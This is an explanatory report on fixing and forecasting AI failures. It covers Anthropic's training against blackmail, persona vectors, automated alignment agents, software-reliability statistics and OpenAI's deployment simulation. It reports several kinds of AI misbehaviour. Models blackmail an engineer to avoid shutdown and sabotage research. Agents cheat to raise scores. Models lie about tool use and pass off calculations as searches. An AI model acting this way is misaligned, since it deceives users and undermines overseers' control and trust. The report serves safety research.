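Anthropic has published an unusually clear experiment on this. In 2025 the company showed that models from several developers sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first looked for the cause. They concluded that Claude's training had mostly left a gap rather than rewarded such behaviour. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had been ordinary chat, without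 the tools that an agent uses. In unfamiliar situations the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One clue was that it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on more dilemmas of the same kind. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved properly, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. They then measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

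This helped surprisingly little, although every transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation. The researchers got much better results when they prompted the model to think about its values while writing the training replies, then deleted the prompt before training. These replies explained why the model was declining. In a third approach, they replaced the similar dilemmas with conversations in which a user facing an ethical problem asked for advice and the model gave a thoughtful answer.

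| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

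The advice data worked as well as a set of material on similar dilemmas that was 28 times the size. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

The last two rows of the table look equally good on the three tests, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a product. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

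A narrow fix of this sort can be worse than no fix, because it makes the test unreliable. Before the extra training, developers could tell from a high blackmail rate that something was wrong with the model. Afterwards, the rate is low whether or not the wider problem remains. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its audit.

Kutasov and colleagues think training on failing cases is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's refusals, but inadequate when the observed failure is a symptom of something broader. Correcting the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds would have completely repaired that answer. But training a model to stop blackmailing people would not be enough if it started committing forgery instead.

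Other experiments give mixed evidence on how far the effects of such training extend. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which description of proper behaviour they had read beforehand. This also suggests that a model learns more from examples when it has already learned the reasons for them.

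OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, training on documents about good or bad AI made no substantial difference. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Still, they mean that a developer can't assume a fix made early in training will last to the end, and has to test for it again.

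Anthropic doesn't regard the problem as solved either. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it thought and when asked what Claude thinks, which suggests the model had not fully taken on the character it was trained to have. They also acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

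### Preventing a trait during training

Developers can also try to stop a bad trait from forming. Anthropic's 2025 study of persona vectors offered ways to prevent a trait and to suppress it after it forms, so the two approaches can be compared within one method.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the technique. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers start from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and automatically produce two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

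*v* = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

To suppress the trait in a finished model, they shift its activations at a chosen layer while it is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the original activation and *α* is negative. A positive *α* makes the trait stronger. This correction needs no retraining, and a developer can apply it as soon as a fault comes to light. But it leaves the unwanted tendency in the weights and pushes against it in every reply, including all the replies that had nothing wrong with them. That could reduce the model's general ability, particularly if the push has to be strong.

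In the preventive version, the developer does the opposite and adds the bad trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. If the training examples contain a lot of flattery, a model normally learns to reproduce it through weight changes that make the model more sycophantic. When the added vector already supplies the sycophancy, the model can match the examples without those changes. The developer then removes the vector before release, and the model keeps whatever else it learned from the examples.

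Prevention should therefore interfere less with the finished model, because nothing alters its activations while people use it. But the developer has to choose the trait before training begins. OpenAI might have done this for sycophancy in April 2025, since researchers had been measuring it for years. It would have been harder to predict that a model might use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search.

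Developers can also use persona vectors to monitor how far a model's activations have moved towards a trait. OpenAI's uneasy testers might have been able to present this measurement alongside the favourable A/B test.

### Faults that developers can measure

The case for fixing known faults is strongest when developers can measure them well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much progress a developer can then make, even without human researchers proposing the fixes.

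In the experiment, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, invented facts, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. It could also see what had worked for the other four.

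For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting another. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

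In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic reports that the best methods its AI agents found reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI designed conversations to provoke the fault, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers' ideas.

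The human baseline came from 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat theirs on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Being able to make so many scored attempts also explains much of the agents' success, since they could discard the many methods that failed without knowing in advance which would work. For this they needed a score that was quick to get, took few resources and was hard to dispute.

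The score also had to draw on more than one benchmark. When the agents worked against just one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in training on similar dilemmas. Using several benchmarks that measure a fault in different ways makes it harder for a model to score better without losing the fault.

The fixes had side effects. The agents had to submit models that kept their general ability. Scores for knowledge and mathematics held steady or rose on most faults, but the score for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the ability tests were small and could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company might well hesitate to ship a model that was more honest but noticeably worse at following instructions.

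Agents that work for a score sometimes try to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier result, and none became a reported method. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives a more pessimistic account of three similar projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. The models sometimes cheated brazenly, and the metrics they were raising often didn't capture what the task was meant to achieve.

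Results on small models may not carry over to the large ones that most people use, but an early trial was promising. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and had to correct all ten faults at once. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

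All of this depends on someone noticing the fault and building a test for it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong. Some faults first appear in the most capable models, and others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

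## How much risk remains after observed failures are fixed

Faults that nobody has noticed stay in the product, so future harm depends on how many there are, how often they appear and how severe they are.

### A model of fixing faults as they appear

Suppose a product has many separate faults, and the developer completely removes each one the first time it causes a failure. Fault *i* causes a failure with probability *pᵢ* in any one interaction, such as a conversation. The chance that it stays hidden through *n* interactions is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. If it is still there, it strikes in the next interaction with probability *pᵢ*. Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate after *n* interactions:

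Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 common faults, each appearing once in 10,000 interactions, and 1,000 rare faults, each appearing once in 100 million. A failure from a common fault causes one unit of harm, and a failure from a rare fault causes 1,000.

| | At release | After a million interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Common faults left | 10 | 0 |
| Rare faults left | 1,000 | about 990 |
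| Failures per million interactions | 1,010 | about 10 |
| Harm per million interactions | 11,000 | about 9,900 |

The failure rate falls by about 99%, because each common fault has had around 100 chances to appear. Each rare fault has had a 1% chance of appearing, so expected harm falls by only about 10%. Complaints would nearly stop, and the developer could easily conclude that the product was safe.

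The result depends on the harm figures. If a rare failure were only 100 times as bad as a common one, fixing the common faults would cut expected harm by about half, and if it were equally bad, by 99%. The result also depends on how many of the rare faults are serious. If only 10 of the 1,000 did 1,000 units of harm and the others did one, fixing the common faults would remove about 90% of the harm. The concern about rare faults therefore depends on a good share of them being severe, and failure rates don't measure severity.

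Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, uses the same expression for a single fault and shows that it is largest when *p* is about 1/*n*. More frequent faults have probably been fixed already, and less frequent ones add little to the failure rate. Any fault therefore adds less than 1/(*en*) to the failure rate, where *e* is about 2.718, and *N* faults together add less than *N*/(*en*). Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, had derived the equivalent limit for running time. In the example, the limit is about 370 failures per million interactions, far above the actual 10. However, it holds for any mixture of fault rates and halves each time use doubles.

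This supports learning from use, though it limits failures and not harm. It also requires an estimate of *N*. Engineers have ways to estimate the number of faults in ordinary software, but in a language model it isn't even clear what counts as one fault.

The rare faults would eventually appear in a popular service too, nearly all 1,000 of them within a billion interactions. By then users would have suffered about 1,000 rare failures, or a million units of harm, compared with 10 units from the first appearances of the common faults. The formula omits this harm because it measures only the risk that remains.

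### Rare faults in ordinary software

Real software can have a similar mixture of faults. In 1984 E. N. Adams published a study of nine large IBM software products. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. One customer could safely ignore such a fault, but if 10,000 customers ran the program continuously, it would cause about two failures a year among them.

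Zhao points out that removing 100 faults that each appear once every 5,000 years would prevent 0.02 failures a year for one user, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of bugs a developer has fixed may therefore be a poor measure of how much more reliable its product has become.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent faults found early. For most faults found late in a product's life, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix, partly because fixes can introduce new errors. This advice is sensible when failures are about equally bad, but not when a fault could do 1,000 times the usual harm.

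Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and removing them reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

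Dividing faults into two groups is a simplification. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The rates can then span many orders of magnitude, with no clear boundary between common and rare faults.

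### What a clean test record proves

Testing before release also cannot rule out failures that are rare relative to the number of trials. If a failure has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100, but cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 200.

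For a chatbot that will hold a billion conversations, the rule gives these limits:

| Test conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But to show that fewer than one failure is likely in the one billion conversations the service will ever hold, the developer would need to run about three billion tests without a failure.

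Testing a model on three billion conversations may be feasible, because a company can simulate many at once. At an invented cost of one cent each, they would cost $30 million, which a large developer might pay to rule out a disaster. But it would have to pay again for the next model, and it would need an automated grader to judge the conversations. If the grader raised a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check. This is why researchers look for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen from much smaller samples.

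The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones, for instance when they come from the same users or rely on the same retrieved documents.

Someone must also notice the failure when it happens. If users report only one failure in 100, then after a billion conversations without a report, the true rate could still be as high as 300 failures per billion. Flattery is one such failure, since the people it harms may enjoy it and not report it.

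### Why aviation engineers could not rely on testing

Engineers working on aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

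In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would expect to wait more than a million years for one failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

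They also asked whether fixing faults during testing would shorten the time needed. In one experimental program, fixing the first six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last one. Despite the rapid early improvement, it was still impractical to show by testing that the program met the requirement.

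Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by another route. For someone with no other evidence, the probability that software which has run without failure for *t*₀ hours will run for another *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Knowledge of how the software was built can raise these figures. But for a modest test to justify a very strong claim, an engineer has to be mostly convinced of it before the test begins.

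Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough to quantify its reliability. A chatbot with a billion conversations is at the other extreme in the number of inputs it handles.

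Long use by many people can provide the missing evidence, but only after they have taken the risk, and even then the record can be misleading. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

They advise designing the system around the software so that safety doesn't depend on the software being nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a sandbox or a backup limits the damage a coding agent can do with a bad delete command, even one caused by a fault nobody has seen before, though it doesn't make the agent less likely to issue that command.

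### Right once and right every time

The best AI models still have some faults that are far more common than those in the invented example. Google researchers measured these more common faults using 544 easy questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

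Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family of related questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. All five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so they mostly had the necessary ability but didn't use it reliably.

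Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The figures are also a poor guide to how often people run into mistakes, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Zhao would class this as testing to find faults, which deliberately favours hard cases, not testing to estimate how often faults appear in ordinary use.

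One correct answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a model gives a wrong refund rule in one answer out of ten. After an attempted repair, the developer asks the question again and gets the right answer, but this would have happened 90% of the time without any repair. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the model now gets this question wrong less than 1% of the time.

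### What changes when the assumptions fail

The simple model leaves out several things that happen in practice, some of which make waiting for incidents look better and others worse. The table shows how three of them would change the invented example after a million interactions.

| Change to the example | Rare faults left | Fall in failure rate | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 99% | 10% |
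| People notice only 1 failure in 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 6% |
| Rare faults share causes in groups of 100, and one fix removes a group | about 370 | over 99% | 67% |
| Each harmful rare failure has 99 near misses, all noticed | about 370 | over 99% | 67% |

Shared causes give the best reason for optimism. If 100 faults have the same cause, a developer may need to see only one of them to fix them all. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests that better vision would remove many errors at once, though these errors may well have several causes. However, the fix has to address the cause, and Anthropic's first attempt to train its model not to blackmail mostly failed to do that.

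Shared causes can also defeat safeguards, such as running several versions of a program written by different teams and letting them vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But when researchers tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A developer that uses one language model to check another should expect something similar, especially if both were trained on the same data.

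A near miss reveals a fault without causing lasting damage. A user might stop a coding agent just before it deletes the wrong folder, or lose files and restore them from a backup. A developer that records and investigates these events can find a dangerous fault before it harms anyone. But the complaint about Sydney in India was a warning of this sort, and nobody responsible for Bing acted on it. Some faults may also give no warning before they cause harm.

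A fix that doesn't work is a small problem if the fault is common, because the fault soon reappears and the developer can try again. A fix that creates a new fault is worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure. They also cite evidence from Adams that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

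The model treats *pᵢ*, the chance that a given fault appears in a conversation, as fixed, but it depends on who is using the product and for what. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone trying to trigger a particular rare fault, and each attempt works one time in 100. The fault then appears about once in a million conversations instead of once in 100 million. If this happened to all the rare faults, the developer would find most of them within a million conversations, but the remaining harm would still be about 37 times as high as in the original example. If hired testers look for the faults on a copy that nobody depends on, the developer can find them without the harm.

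Ordinary users can cause a milder version of the same effect. In one of Bishop's examples, testers run one part of a program 99 times as often as another of equal length. If customers then use both parts equally, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold. Bishop also shows data from a commercial electronic switch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because it had moved from field trials to full service. A developer that widens a limited release should prepare for such a drop, even if the product hasn't changed.

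A developer that replaces its model may lose much of what it learned from the previous one. If the chatbot in the example got a new model every million interactions, and each model brought 1,000 new rare faults, users would encounter about 10 rare failures per model and the number of rare faults would never shrink. Regression tests would help with old faults that returned, but not with new ones. Zhao adds that evidence about a service may no longer apply after the developer changes the system prompt, filters or search sources, or after the users change.

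New models can also remove faults. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gave two models the same diagnostic cases three times each. Switching to the stronger model cut the share of cases solved on some but not all attempts from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Such an upgrade removes many common failures without the developer having to study each one. Three attempts per case can't show whether it also removes failures that occur once in 100 million.

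## Predicting failures before release

Ordinary tests measure how often a model fails, and by the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. They don't measure how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answered a request safely might answer it harmfully on the next try. Researchers can measure the chance of a harmful answer and use it to predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

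### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 produces the behaviour once in 100 tries on average. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000.

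The worst query tends to get worse as the number of queries grows, because a larger collection contains more unusual ones. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives three possible shapes for the distribution of the largest of many independent draws. They assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The highest scores then lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries:

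−log(−log *pₙ*) = *a* + *b* log *n*,

where *pₙ* is the elicitation probability that about one query in *n* exceeds.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. Extending the line through these two points gives the last two rows of the table.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
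|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | about 0.05 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | about 0.13 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The worst query the developer has seen fails once in 100 tries, but the developer should expect one that fails about once in eight tries if 100,000 queries arrive. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest-scoring test queries, because with only two points, an error in either one would change the whole forecast.

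A service can be risky even if it never receives a very bad query. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ* and users send each query once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*).

If a model receives 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this total risk and the chance of failure on the worst query.

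The method was tested on 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

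However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02. They were tiny because Jones and colleagues usually measured the chance that the model would write one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but far lower than the chance that it would give any harmful answer. When they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked these for useful information, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of only about 1.5.

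They also tried the method on models that nobody was attacking. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probability of the bad answer under the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average. But the error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not.

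The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. A developer can roughly meet this assumption by drawing its test queries from past use or a small trial release, but attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and users find new things to ask for. How far the method extrapolates also matters. The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

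### Sampling from a less safe copy

A developer has to measure the elicitation probabilities before extrapolating from them, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without trying to get around the models' refusals. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

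| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With only one answer per request, the second and third models would have looked equally safe and the last three nearly perfect. Ten thousand answers per request reveal the differences, but are too expensive to collect for every request a developer cares about.

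Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. They make a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which the harmful answers are common, and sample from that instead. Then they weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the less safe copy does, the estimate from *k* answers is

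(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. If a developer takes 500 answers from the original, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful. If the original were 1/5,000 as likely as the copy to write each of those 250, each would count as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original would then be 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches its actual rate.

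Angell and colleagues make the copy by steering, the technique behind persona vectors, with a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. The copy must still resemble the original. If it writes harmful answers in a style the original would hardly ever use, nearly all the weights will be close to zero, and the estimate will depend on the few answers with large ones. The researchers therefore try different steering strengths, blend the copy's word choices with the original's, and sometimes let the copy write only the opening words before the original takes over. They use a tenth of the requests to find the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

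The method generally matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, where it reduced the number of answers needed most when the fault was rare.

Angell and colleagues used a more efficient way of measuring these rates to study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The paraphrasing often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. One request drew a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 about once in 8 million tries, while a paraphrase of it did so 28% of the time. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the request in general. But they could reliably predict the highest rates among 70% of the paraphrases from the other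 30%, so a developer can learn about untested wordings by testing enough others.

An AI judge decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes limit the method. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, better sampling can't bring the estimate much below that rate. The experiments also used small sets of requests, each answered in a single turn by a model that doesn't reason before it replies. Steering a model requires access to its weights, so most outsiders can't test commercial models this way.

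Earlier work was narrower still. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with other methods in a simple setting where the model produces only one word fragment.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and gives each answer a severity score, such as its length. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe answers and makes small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as severe as the mildest of the 100. This produces a new group of 1,000, and the process repeats. Each round narrows the search to the most severe tenth of the previous group, so the probability that a random prompt would produce an answer that severe falls by a factor of ten.

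They used this to estimate how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 6,000 tokens in reply to a short random prompt. After three rounds of narrowing, about 23% of the answers exceeded that length, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or roughly 1 in 4,300. The run took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer.

This estimate applies only to the random prompts, each made of about 40 word fragments chosen with the help of a small open model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of these prompts. Choosing the fragments with a different small model changed some estimates a hundredfold, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates in real use. They measured only overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power. Applying the method to more serious harm would require a severity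 score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to causing that harm.

### Simulating a release

All these methods begin with a behaviour that someone has chosen to look for. OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real conversations instead, so it can also turn up faults nobody had in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations at random, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
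2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each kind, new or already known, and count how often it occurs. The result is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

OpenAI tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech, help with violent crime, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. OpenAI included only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

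It compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from its existing safety tests, which cover nine of the categories and use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was in the previous model.

The simulation's clearest success was in predicting whether a problem would become more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the older tests offered a comparison. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), including all seven (54%) that the older tests got right. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right involved extremist content, where the older tests had recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not show a change. The simulation's lead was narrower when smaller changes were included,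 with 20 of 27 correct compared with 16 for the older tests.

According to OpenAI, the forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. That is accurate enough to help in choosing which problems to work on before a launch.

However, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It had the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI can't take full advantage of this pattern because it doesn't know before a release which categories will change that much.

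The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

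The forecast for lying about tools would have been useful because it gave warning of a threefold increase. But someone who trusted the forecasts in the last two rows would have expected large improvements in behaviours that got worse. Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. OpenAI filed its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. After the release, OpenAI made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The published comparisons use that second set, with corrections to some of the data for the simpler methods. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

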